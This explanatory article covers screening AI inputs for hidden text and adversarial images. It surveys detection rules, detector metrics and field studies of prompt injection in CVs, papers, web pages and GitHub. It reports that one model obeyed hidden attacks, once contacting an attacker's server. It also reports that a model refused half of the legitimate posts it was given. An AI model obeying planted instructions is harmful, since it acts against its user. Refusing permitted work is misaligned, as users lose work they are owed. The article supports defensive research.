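# Input screening before model processing: hidden-text rules and adversarial-image detectors

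## What is input screening, and what is it meant to catch?

Input screening is any check that a system runs on a text, document or image before its main AI model processes it. The check may be a few lines of code that search for invisible characters, or a second neural network trained to recognise tampered photographs. Depending on the result, the system passes the input to the model, cleans it, flags it or rejects it.

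Input screening mainly targets hidden text and adversarial examples. Hidden text is text that software extracts from an input but that a person looking at the displayed input does not see. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong.

### From upload to model

Suppose a job applicant uploads a CV as a PDF to a service that summarises candidates. A PDF is like a list of drawing instructions that records the font, size, colour and position of each run of text. Rendering turns these instructions into the page a person sees, while text extraction pulls out the characters without displaying anything. Anthropic's *PDF support* documentation says the company's system converts each page into an image and gives its Claude models both the image and the extracted text. OpenAI's *File inputs* guide describes the same arrangement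 for PDFs, but for Word files the interface extracts only text, so a model given the CV as a Word file would have no image of the page to compare with the text.

A check can run at several points along this route, and its position determines what evidence it can use. The raw file still holds colours and coordinates, so a program can look for white lettering or text placed beyond the page edge. Extracted text is easier to search, but it has usually lost the colours and coordinates. In *CrackedPDFs*, a benchmark of 29,322 generated PDFs, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out that most defences start only after text extraction. In their tests, PromptGuard, a classifier trained to spot injected instructions, caught few of them when given only extracted text.

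The rendered page shows what the reader sees, so it can help detect text that is never drawn only when compared with the text extracted from the file. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) takes a suspicious passage from the extracted text, renders the part of the page where it sits, and runs optical character recognition (OCR, software that reads text from an image) on the result. Any words in the extracted text that are missing from the OCR output are evidence of hiding, whatever method was used to hide them.

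A photograph takes a shorter route, but the system often shrinks it along the way. In an example from Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a 1920×1080 image is reduced to 1456×819 for models on the standard resolution tier, which removes over 40% of its pixels. The system then pads the edges with blank space to reach a multiple of 28 pixels. Older image classifiers shrink images much more. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) notes that two widely used ones, VGG19 and ResNet, expect 224×224 pixels. Shrinking removes fine detail, and *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) lists this loss among three prominent causes of poor performance in vision-language models, which take images and text together.

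Shrinking an image can also reveal content that was not visible at full size. Many scaling algorithms compute the small picture from only a fraction of the pixels in the large one. An attacker who changes just those pixels can control what the small picture shows while the large one looks unchanged. *Decamouflage* (2020) gives the example of a picture that looks like a sheep to a person but becomes a wolf when resized for the classifier. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) reports the same effect with written instructions, which became legible only after Google's Gemini command-line tool and other products scaled the image down.

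So a check on the uploaded photograph may examine a different picture from the one the model gets. Checking the resized image avoids this problem if the check uses the same scaling method and target size as the model. ScaleGuard, a defence in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), rejects an image when text that is absent at full size appears consistently in shrunken copies.

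### Hidden text, injected instructions and adversarial examples

White letters on a white page are the best-known form of hidden text. Other forms include tiny type, text positioned off the page, and characters with no visible shape, such as the Unicode zero-width space (U+200B). Some hidden text is harmless. For example, many scanned documents have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable.

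The main worry is hidden text that contains instructions. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions, so anyone who can put text where an application will fetch it may be able to steer that application. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) sets out the usual case, which has three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an AI agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults but that has no authority to direct it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model for the strengths and weaknesses of a candidate whose CV contains an instruction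 to call that candidate the best fit.

That sentence could be in plain sight. Injections can be hidden, and *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, mentions Unicode tag characters as a way to do this. But a rule that looks for hidden text will miss an injection in ordinary black type. Conversely, Murray observes that his own paper prints many example injections, so a classifier working on its text alone would probably flag it, although the paper hides nothing.

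Carlini and Wagner (2017) define adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Let C(x) be the label that a classifier gives to an image x, and suppose that x is natural, meaning that nobody made it with hostile intent, and that its label is l. Then x′ is an adversarial example if it is close to x and C(x′) ≠ l. In the targeted version, the attacker picks a particular wrong label t and needs C(x′) = t. The difference between the two images, x′ − x, is the perturbation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures of a panda that look identical to the eye, only one of which the network labels correctly.

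Murray compares hidden prompts to adversarial examples. The most important similarity for screening is that a person and a machine perceive the same input differently, so having a person check the input first offers little protection.

They leave different traces, though. Hidden text has to exist in the file as characters, and something must keep those characters out of view, such as a colour that matches the background, a coordinate outside the page, or a code point with no shape. Murray describes nine hiding methods, including fonts that draw the wrong shape for a letter, and an engineer can write a rule to test for each one.

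An image altered by a perturbation still consists of ordinary pixel values. A value might change from 136 to 137, for example, and neither is unusual. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why such small changes can be enough to alter a model's output. In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum w·x of the input values, so adding a perturbation η changes it by w·η. If each of the n input values changes by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the output, the output rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. With an average magnitude of 0.01 and a change of 1/255 in each value, the output rises by about 5.9, and no single pixel accounts for a noticeable part of the increase. A detector therefore has to rely on statistics of the whole image, or on how a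 network responds to it.

Image-scaling attacks fall between the two. They alter pixels, but at regular intervals set by the scaling algorithm. Quiring and colleagues found that this regularity produces peaks at predictable places in the image's frequency spectrum (a description of the picture as a sum of waves).

### How large a perturbation may be

The word "close" in the definition needs a measure. Researchers mostly use a norm, which is a single number for the size of the whole change. If d₁, d₂, …, dₙ are the changes to the individual pixel values, two common choices are:

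- the L2 norm, ‖d‖₂ = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²), which is ordinary straight-line distance;
- the L-infinity norm, ‖d‖∞ = max |dᵢ|, which is the largest change to any one value.

A grey image has four pixels with values 100, 120, 140 and 160. One attacker changes them to 105, 125, 135 and 165, so the differences are 5, 5, −5 and 5. This change has an L2 norm of √(25 + 25 + 25 + 25) = 10 and an L-infinity norm of 5. Another attacker changes only the first pixel, to 110, so both norms are 10. A limit of L-infinity ≤ 8 permits the first change but not the second, while a limit of L2 ≤ 10 permits both.

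An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers often rescale this range to run from 0 to 1. One step is then 1/255, and a limit of 8/255 means that no value may move by more than eight steps. In a full-size picture, the two norms can differ greatly. Changing each of those 150,528 values by one step gives an L-infinity norm of 1 step and an L2 norm of about 388 steps, and hardly anyone would notice the change.

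Carlini and Wagner rightly claim only that images a small distance apart will likely look similar, because the norm used to measure that distance only approximates human perception. A detector tested at one distance limit may behave differently at another, so its results mean little without the limit used in the test.

### Pass, clean, flag or reject

After the check, the system can pass the input to the model unchanged. It can also clean the input by deleting invisible characters or stripping out instructions, then pass on the rest; *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* proposes a filter of this type. It can flag the input by recording a warning or sending the input to a person. Or it can reject the input, so that the model never receives it.

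Cleaning an input and detecting an attack are separate jobs. A defender can stop image-scaling attacks by switching to a scaling algorithm that gives every pixel equal weight. But as Quiring and colleagues stress, the defender then never learns that anyone attempted an attack, which matters to someone who wants to vet an image collection or identify the attacker. Cleaning also has to suit the attack. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, generic preprocessing left the success rate of the paper's attack at 67–69% on a set of 100 images, compared with 68% with no defence.

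### Scoring a detector

A detector usually produces a score, and the system flags every input whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose that a detector has screened 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are harmful (the counts are invented):

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags (80/100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags (45/900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful (80/125, or 64%). F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.71. Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector classifies correctly, is 93.5%, but a detector that never flagged anything would still score 90%.

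These figures all apply to a single threshold. At a lower threshold, the detector might catch 90 of the harmful inputs but flag 135 harmless ones, which would raise recall to 90%, triple the false positive rate to 15% and reduce precision to 40%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means that every harmful input scores higher than every harmless one.

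A detector can rank files well and still misclassify some of them. Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested their best detector on 973 PDFs with injected text, each paired with a harmless file built from the same base document. The detector scored the injected file higher in every pair, but when it classified each of the 1,946 files as injected or harmless, it got 95.9% right and made about 80 errors.

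Precision also falls as the base rate, the share of inputs that are harmful before screening, falls, so a low false positive rate is important. Murray reports a rate of about 0.092% for PhantomLint, or roughly one false alarm per 1,100 harmless documents.

### What the attacker knows

None of these numbers means much without a statement of whom the detector faced. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers.

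- The zero-knowledge attacker prepares adversarial examples against the model and is unaware that a detector exists.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how its owner trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data, defeat the substitute, and hope that the same images defeat the original. Often they do, a property called transferability.
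- The perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the detector's parameters, and searches for an image that fools model and detector together.

The last of these is a white-box attacker, and an attack designed with the defence in mind is an adaptive attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a similar scale of black-box, gray-box and white-box attacks, but it measures knowledge of the whole machine-learning system. Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker, by contrast, may know the classifier perfectly and lack knowledge only of the detector.

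The three levels of attacker knowledge also give an order for testing. A detector that misses attacks from someone unaware of it will do no better against someone who has studied it. A detector that withstands an attacker with perfect knowledge needs no separate test against an attacker with limited knowledge. Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors this way, and all ten failed against an attacker who targeted them specifically.

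The ranking of detectors can reverse when attackers adapt to them. Quiring and colleagues tested detectors for image-scaling attacks that replaced the whole picture. Frequency analysis caught every attack by an adversary who ignored the detector, but it did not withstand an adaptive one. Methods that compared pixels directly were slightly weaker against the first adversary but withstood the adaptive one.

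## How common is hidden text, and do models obey it?

People have hidden text for AI models in CVs, research papers, court filings and emails. Researchers found it in roughly one CV in a hundred, but in only one or two of every 100,000 web pages or posts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Attacks made up only 2% of the hidden text aimed at AI on GitHub, but more than half of the injections on the web were meant to disrupt the model reading them. In tests, most models ignored most of the instructions found on GitHub and the web. They were much more likely to follow a hidden request that fitted the task they already had.

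### Documented cases

White text in CVs is older than language models. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found hidden lists of skills in CVs from 2019, when the likely target was keyword-search software.

Researchers later hid prompts in their papers to influence AI reviewers. Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review. Ten of the prompts were demands for a positive review, three were instructions to recommend acceptance, and another listed four strengths for the review to emphasize. By November 2026, such prompts had also turned up in published papers, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026). The publisher Taylor & Francis retracted an article from a biomechanics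 journal after its authors confirmed that they had hidden instructions for an AI reviewer in it, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review*.

The court case is from Connecticut, where a man representing himself filed a motion in July 2026 containing tiny white text that told any AI model reading the document to make its output agree with him. The judge noticed and ordered him to explain why he should not face sanctions. Techdirt reported in August that he then hid more text in later filings as a joke, and said the original instructions were an audit of the court's AI systems. Earlier in 2026, a Brazilian labour court had fined lawyers for hiding a prompt in a filing.

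Criminals have used hidden text in phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. The email carried a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and a hidden prompt for the recipient's AI assistant. If the person overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as urgent in an inbox summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

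### Conference organisers hid text too

In 2026, the organisers of two major machine learning conferences hid prompts in the papers under review to catch reviewers who had delegated their reviews to a language model.

The first was the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe its method in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each submission. They then added to the PDF an instruction, invisible to human readers, that told a model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both phrases by coincidence. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every flagged review.

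The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. The organisers rejected 497 papers because the reviewers responsible for them were among these 506.

The organisers acknowledged that the trap was easy to avoid and might catch only the most careless reviewers. Someone who gave the PDF to a model and then rewrote the output could escape, and so could someone who only used a model to polish their own draft. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey in which 22.5% of responding reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway. The 506 reviewers caught were about 3% of the conference's 17,000, but that total includes reviewers who were allowed some help from a model. The trap probably missed many reviewers who broke the ban. If the survey answers were typical, it could have caught them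 all only if the ban covered about 2,250 reviewers.

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) also used hidden prompts to catch AI-written reviews, which confused some reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that computer scientist Sören Auer sometimes converts papers to Word before reading them, which made some of the prompts visible. He initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt, but changed his mind after finding one in a second paper. Automated screening could lead to the same mistake. A reliable hidden-text rule would have flagged all of ICML's more than 24,000 submissions, and almost none of those flags would have been evidence against an author.

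### CVs

The claim that about 1% of CVs contain prompt injections comes from Zhang and colleagues, who worked with the recruitment software company hireEZ on 196,682 CVs stripped of personal details. Of these, 83,277 came from a candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019. Rules picked out text that was tiny, close to its background in colour or barely visible when rendered. A language model then classified each passage as an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident of formatting. This process flagged 2,030 CVs.

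The researchers use "injection" more broadly than most. More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained no instructions, only hidden content such as extra skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Based on their percentages, about 140 CVs contained instructions, or roughly one in 1,400.

The rate is not clearly rising either. In the applicant-tracking data, it stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The paper's abstract mentions a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, which fits the number of such CVs better than their share. In the candidate-matching product, the estimated number kept growing because more people applied.

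Zhang and colleagues' figure of 1% is a reasonable estimate, but it could be too high or too low. Their checks do not quite establish that it is a conservative lower bound, as they call it. Manual review suggested that about 14% of the flagged CVs were false alarms, caused by things like decorative text or watermark fragments left by a file converter. To look for missed cases, they read 100 of the 61,151 CVs that two different detectors had passed, and found no hidden text. But finding none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, three times the rate they reported.

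Detectors that used only the wording did badly. The researchers assembled 10,000 CVs, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text. PromptGuard found five of the 100, and PromptArmor, which uses a language model to check whether a text contains an injection, found seven. A third detector, DataSentinel, found 87, but it flagged nearly all of the 10,000 CVs, giving it a precision of 0.9%. Hidden text is hard to detect from wording alone because, for example, a hidden list of programming languages reads just like a visible one.

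### The open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). These made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variants of an order to disregard earlier instructions, because a machine-learning detector would have been too expensive. They found 27,860 matches in Common Crawl and added 3,346 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet.

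A match might come from a tutorial or news article about prompt injection, so two reviewers grouped similar matches, labelled the groups, and inspected the unresolved cases one by one. They asked whether the text was an instruction to a model or only quoted or explained one. The researchers did not apply this test to HTTP response headers, which a server sends with a page and browsers do not display. They counted every match in a header as genuine, because such phrases have no ordinary reason to be there. In total, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

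The researchers searched Censys and Shodan specifically for injections, so only the Common Crawl data gives a rate. It contained 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million, and those pages belonged to just 285 hosts. Across all three sources, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times.

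About 87% of the injections were invisible to users. Most of these were in places browsers never display, including headers, code comments, and data meant for search engines. Another 4,608 injections were in ordinary page elements, which the researchers loaded in a browser in January 2026. Of these, 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible, and most of the rest had disappeared since the crawl.

The commonest ways of hiding text within a page were:

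- a colour too close to the background (2,397 cases);
- another element covering the text (1,860);
- a position outside the visible part of the window (1,802);
- tiny type (1,358);
- an element no more than one pixel wide or high (851).

Many pages combined several of these. The colour test counted any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines, as hidden, so some of it may have been readable with effort.

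The researchers also sorted the injections by aim. The counts overlap because one injection could have several aims.

| Aim | Injections | Typical request |
|---|---:|---|
| Disrupt the model | 8,894 | Return random numbers or nonsense |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Expose AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a telltale phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
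| Promote something | 1,521 | Praise a product or cite this page |
| Steal information | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and the next two aims as defensive, but the distinction is unclear. Very few injections aimed at outright theft, and site operators had placed 78% of all injections on their own sites. The main targets were programs that copy pages in bulk. An operator who tells such a program to output random numbers may well be protecting the site, just like one who forbids training on it.

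The researchers rightly present their count as a lower bound, because the search could only find injections that used phrases on its list. They report that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task, but the list was built largely around phrases for doing that, so the search was unlikely to find much else. It could also miss injections that were disguised, worded differently, written in other languages or placed inside images. Common Crawl contains little from behind logins, and a site could show an injection only to AI agents and serve the crawler a clean page.

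### GitHub

AI agents on GitHub sort bug reports, review proposed code changes and sometimes write the changes themselves, which requires reading text that anyone with an account can post. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposed changes) and comments on both. These included every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million in total. The rest came from GH Archive, a partial public record of activity on the site.

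They first tried a keyword search like the one used on the web, checking one month of posts for 3,721 phrases. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text written by repository owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false positives. Of these, 53 were ordinary English, 29 were security reports or discussions quoting an attack, 12 were tests of software that detects or removes injections, and the other 22 were mostly anti-AI notices, checklists and games. About 6% of the candidates were genuine, compared with 43% of the matches in Common Crawl. Programmers often write about prompt injection, and a keyword search mainly finds those discussions.

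Nakibly and Babo therefore searched GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text instead of particular words. They looked only for text hidden in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code. GitHub does not display these notes, but an agent that reads the raw text of a post receives them. The table shows how many items remained after each step.

| Step | Items |
|---|---:|
| Scanned | 142,716,078 |
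| Contained hidden text, after removal of routine bot markers | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast language model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger language model | 13,141 |
| Left after removal of template text | 5,251 |
| Confirmed as aimed at AI | 2,281 |
| Attacks | 43 |

Many projects provide a template for new issues or pull requests, with guidance inside HTML comments. GitHub copies the template into each new post, so the hidden guidance appears to come from the person posting. Nakibly and Babo therefore compared the hidden text with every version of each project's templates since August 2025. This step removed 7,890 items, 60% of those the stronger model had kept.

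They then reviewed all 5,251 remaining items by hand. They rejected 1,901 as false positives or as owners testing their own systems, 11 as declared security tests, and 30 as attacks on ordinary automation with no AI involved. Another 526 were markers that only conventional software read, and they could find no reader for 502 more. That left 2,281, or about one in every 2,150 items with hidden text. Most of the hidden text consisted of notes to human editors, text that someone had disabled without deleting, and markers for software tools.

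The 2,281 items fell into four groups:

- **Coordination (1,519).** Projects used hidden markers to manage their own agents. In one project, an agent posts a hidden claim to a task so that the others leave it alone.
- **Steering (374).** Hidden text shaped what an agent wrote, for example by asking a team's AI reviewer to write in Japanese.
- **Defence (345).** Projects restricted outside agents or asked them to identify themselves. A common instruction told agents not to edit the part of a form meant for a human.
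- **Attacks (43).** Hidden text tried to make someone else's agent act against that person's or project's interests.

Attacks therefore made up 2% of the AI-directed hidden text, and about one in 3.3 million of the items scanned. Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets such as access tokens, 16 tried to make the agent do unrelated tasks for the attacker, and 8 tried to forge the agent's verdict on an issue or pull request. Some were carefully prepared. Nine named the target agent's own tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied how the project had set up the agent. By contrast, eleven were copies of the same bait issue, all posted by one account. In November 2026, 34 of the attacks were still online with their hidden text intact.

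Language models were poor at telling attacks from the other uses. After the template step, the stronger model labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but only 32 of them were. It labelled the other 11 attacks as steering.

Nakibly and Babo also checked the README files, or introductory pages, of the two million most popular repositories, this time for several hiding methods. About 5% contained hidden text, but only 107 repositories had hidden text aimed at AI, and four of those contained attacks. Invisible Unicode characters appeared in 1,777 of the files. Only one file used them to instruct an agent, and almost all the others used them legitimately, such as in emoji or Persian and Arabic spelling.

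These counts exclude visible injections and those in code, commit messages or agent configuration files. They also miss most comments, because GH Archive was far from complete. In August 2026 it held only about 2% of the issues that the researchers had collected directly. Agents coordinate mostly through comments, so that group is probably much larger than 1,519. Manual review removed false alarms but could not recover anything that the first model had missed.

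Hidden text aimed at AI is becoming more common on GitHub. It appeared in 7.0 of every million new issues and pull requests in June 2026, and in 15.4 of every million by September. The growth came from hidden text used for coordination, while attacks showed no clear trend.

### Do models follow hidden instructions?

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 distinct injections from their collection on 13 models, ranging from a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They asked each model to summarise the web page that contained the injection. Every page came in four versions, which made 5,200 trials:

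- plain text, with all the HTML removed;
- the full HTML;
- the raw response from the server, including its headers;
- a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displayed it.

The models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% each for the HTML and the snapshot, and 0.2% for the raw response. The smallest models followed it most often, at 8% on plain text. The researchers attribute the differences between formats to structure, which shows a model where the text came from. In HTML, the model can see that an instruction is inside an invisible element, but in plain text the instruction looks like any other sentence on the page.

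Some models failed to produce a usable answer when the input was very long, which happened in 20% of the HTML trials and 26% of the raw ones. These failures do not explain the difference from plain text, because counting only the trials that produced an answer raises the rates to about 1.4% and 0.3%, still well below the plain-text rate.

The plain-text rate of 3.9% may be too low. Most injections in the full collection were in headers, comments or metadata, which conversion to plain text normally discards. If the sample of 100 had a similar mix, many of its injections never reached the model in those trials, and the rate among those that did would be higher.

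In six cases, a model pointed out the malicious instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks on five newer models. They set up each model as the kind of agent the attack had targeted, with tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The tools were fake, so the researchers could safely record what a model tried to do. They gave each model each post once with its HTML comments and once without.

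| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, followed any of the attacks. It followed eight, or 19%, which rises to about a quarter if the eleven copies of the bait issue count as one attack. In one case it contacted the attacker's server and printed details of the system it was running on. Seven of those eight attacks targeted agents that sort new issues. Projects run these agents on every new post, so a small, fast model is a natural choice.

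Opus followed none of the attacks, but it gave no answer to half of the posts, so it did not do the legitimate work on those. It still refused six posts after the researchers removed the comments, apparently because of something in the visible text.

No model followed an attack once the comments were removed, which was almost inevitable because all 43 attacks had been inside them. Removing comments would also break the hidden markers that projects use to run their own agents. The test had other limits, since each model got only one attempt at each post and the system prompts only approximated those of real projects.

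The ICML trap worked far more often. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, Agarwal and colleagues found that most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The most likely reason is that the request did not look hostile and a model could comply while still doing what its user wanted. Most injections on the web tell a model to abandon its task, while the ICML instruction asked for two extra phrases in a review that the model was already writing. Low compliance with crude attacks is therefore weak evidence that models will resist subtler ones.

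A prompt can also fail without the model resisting it. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test of one of the prompts found in the arXiv papers, a demand for a positive review with no negatives. The model mentioned negatives anyway. It rated the paper very highly, but it gave a similarly positive review without the prompt.

Nobody has shown how much hidden text changes real hiring decisions. Zhang and colleagues had no data on outcomes and chose not to test live systems. In controlled experiments, Baxi found that self-promotional text with no new qualifications reliably raised an applicant's ranking when candidates were similar and few used it, but the advantage collapsed once many did. The hidden skills that dominate the CV data do not require the model to obey anything, because a model that ignores every hidden instruction may still credit the applicant with those skills.

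## How do rules find invisible characters?

Software stores text as a sequence of code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. A rule for invisible characters checks this sequence for their numbers, which takes a few lines of code and very little computing time. Deciding what to do with a match is harder, because almost every invisible character has a legitimate use.

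### Why a model can read what the screen does not show

A font supplies a shape for each visible character. Some code points have no shape because they only control the text around them, for example by marking where a line may break or preventing two letters from joining. A browser applies their effect or ignores them, and draws nothing either way.

A language model's tokenizer, which cuts text into the units (tokens) that the model processes, works on code points or the bytes that store them, not on the shapes a reader sees. Many tokenizers have no single token for a rare character and use several smaller ones, so the character still reaches the model. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, tried 130 invisible characters on ten tokenizers. Only one tokenizer ignored any of the characters, and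 it ignored six. GPT-4o's tokenizer used four tokens for each of 64 of these characters, more than it needs for most English words.

These characters probably also appear in models' training data. When Li and colleagues rebuilt six public pipelines for cleaning training data, five removed none of the 130 characters and the sixth removed seven.

Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* gives a harmless example. The linguistics blog posted a file of 14 code points, with the blog's name in invisible letters between two square brackets. Many browsers show only the brackets, but some readers saw a row of accented letters because their browsers had detected the wrong encoding.

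### The characters that rules look for

Tag characters, which occupy the range U+E0000 to U+E007F, include an invisible copy of each printable ASCII character (the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation). They can therefore hold whole sentences of hidden text, a technique known as ASCII smuggling. Riley Goodside, a security researcher, demonstrated it against ChatGPT in January 2024. Unicode introduced tag characters to label the language of a text and later deprecated that use. Their one routine use today is to spell out the region codes in the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales.

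The zero-width space (U+200B) marks a possible line break in scripts that do not put spaces between words, such as Thai. The zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) separates two letters that would otherwise connect, which Persian spelling often requires. The zero-width joiner (U+200D) joins letters in several Indian scripts and combines separate emoji into one picture. Spammers have long put zero-width characters inside words so that keyword filters miss those words.

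The 256 variation selectors choose between different forms of the character before them. One of them turns a plain black heart into the red emoji, and others select the form of a Chinese character that appears in a particular person's name. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted them after every character of school-level maths problems, which broke each word into single letters separated by noise. With one selector per character, the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters fell from 95.6% to 57.5%, and with three it fell to 2.2%. DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 70.6% of the problems with three, down from 94.4%. So a strong model may understand text that a weaker model, such as a small classifier screening its input, cannot.

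Direction controls are for text that mixes right-to-left scripts, such as Arabic and Hebrew, with left-to-right ones. They can change the order in which visible characters appear without hiding any. In program code, a human reviewer may therefore see something different from what the compiler processes. Most browsers and editors keep the controls when text is copied and pasted, as KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported, so a programmer can add them to a project without noticing.

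### Four kinds of rule

A match-and-flag rule searches for listed code points and raises a warning when it finds one. GitHub (2025) added such a warning for files that contain hidden Unicode text. GitHub advises readers to open the file in an editor that displays the characters and check whether they are necessary.

Microsoft's email security team tried the simplest rule, which matched any message containing a code point from the tag range (Microsoft, 2026). It kept matching legitimate messages, all of which contained the flag emoji for England, Scotland or Wales. The team excluded those three emoji, but the remaining matches were mostly harmless too. They came from email gateways, mailbox providers and researchers forwarding or testing messages with tag characters.

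Rules can also avoid false alarms by requiring a minimum number of matches. A rule on Cisco's security blog, first published in March 2024, triggers only on more than ten tag characters. One Scottish flag emoji contains six, so it passes, but two in the same message contain twelve and trigger the rule. A minimum count works better against long hidden instructions than against single characters scattered through a text.

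A stripping rule deletes the listed characters and passes on everything else, so the system can process the input without human review. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* provides sample code for this and notes that it turns some flag emojis into plain black flags. As an alternative, AWS suggests configuring its Guardrails product to block any prompt that contains tag characters. Because this doesn't clean the text, AWS advises customers to test it for false positives on their own traffic.

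With an allowlist, the engineer lists the characters that an input may contain, and the rule rejects or removes all others. For example, a field for order numbers might accept only digits and the letters A to Z. The rule also stops invisible characters that the engineer has never heard of. Allowlists suit narrow fields like this one but are difficult to write for free text, where people may use any script.

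The most precise rules accept an invisible character only as part of a valid sequence. A tag character, for example, is suspicious unless it belongs to one of the three flag emoji that use them. The standard for internationalised domain names already treats the zero-width non-joiner this way, permitting it only after certain signs in Indian scripts or between two letters that would otherwise join. These rules take more work to write, and their maintainers must add new joined emoji as Unicode approves them.

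### A flag, a family and a Persian verb

The flag of Scotland looks like one character, but it consists of seven code points:

- U+1F3F4, a waving black flag;
- U+E0067, U+E0062, U+E0073, U+E0063 and U+E0074, the tag letters g, b, s, c and t;
- U+E007F, a "cancel tag" that ends the sequence.

The Scottish flag emoji consists of a black flag followed by six tag characters. A program that supports this sequence draws the Scottish flag, but if a rule strips all tag characters, only the black flag remains.

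A family emoji of a man, a woman and a girl has five code points: the three people and two zero-width joiners. Without the joiners, the people appear as three separate emoji. The Persian verb *mi-khaham* ("I want") has eight code points, one of which is a zero-width non-joiner between the prefix *mi* and the rest of the word. Without it, the letters on either side connect. A Persian reader would still understand the word but see a spelling mistake.

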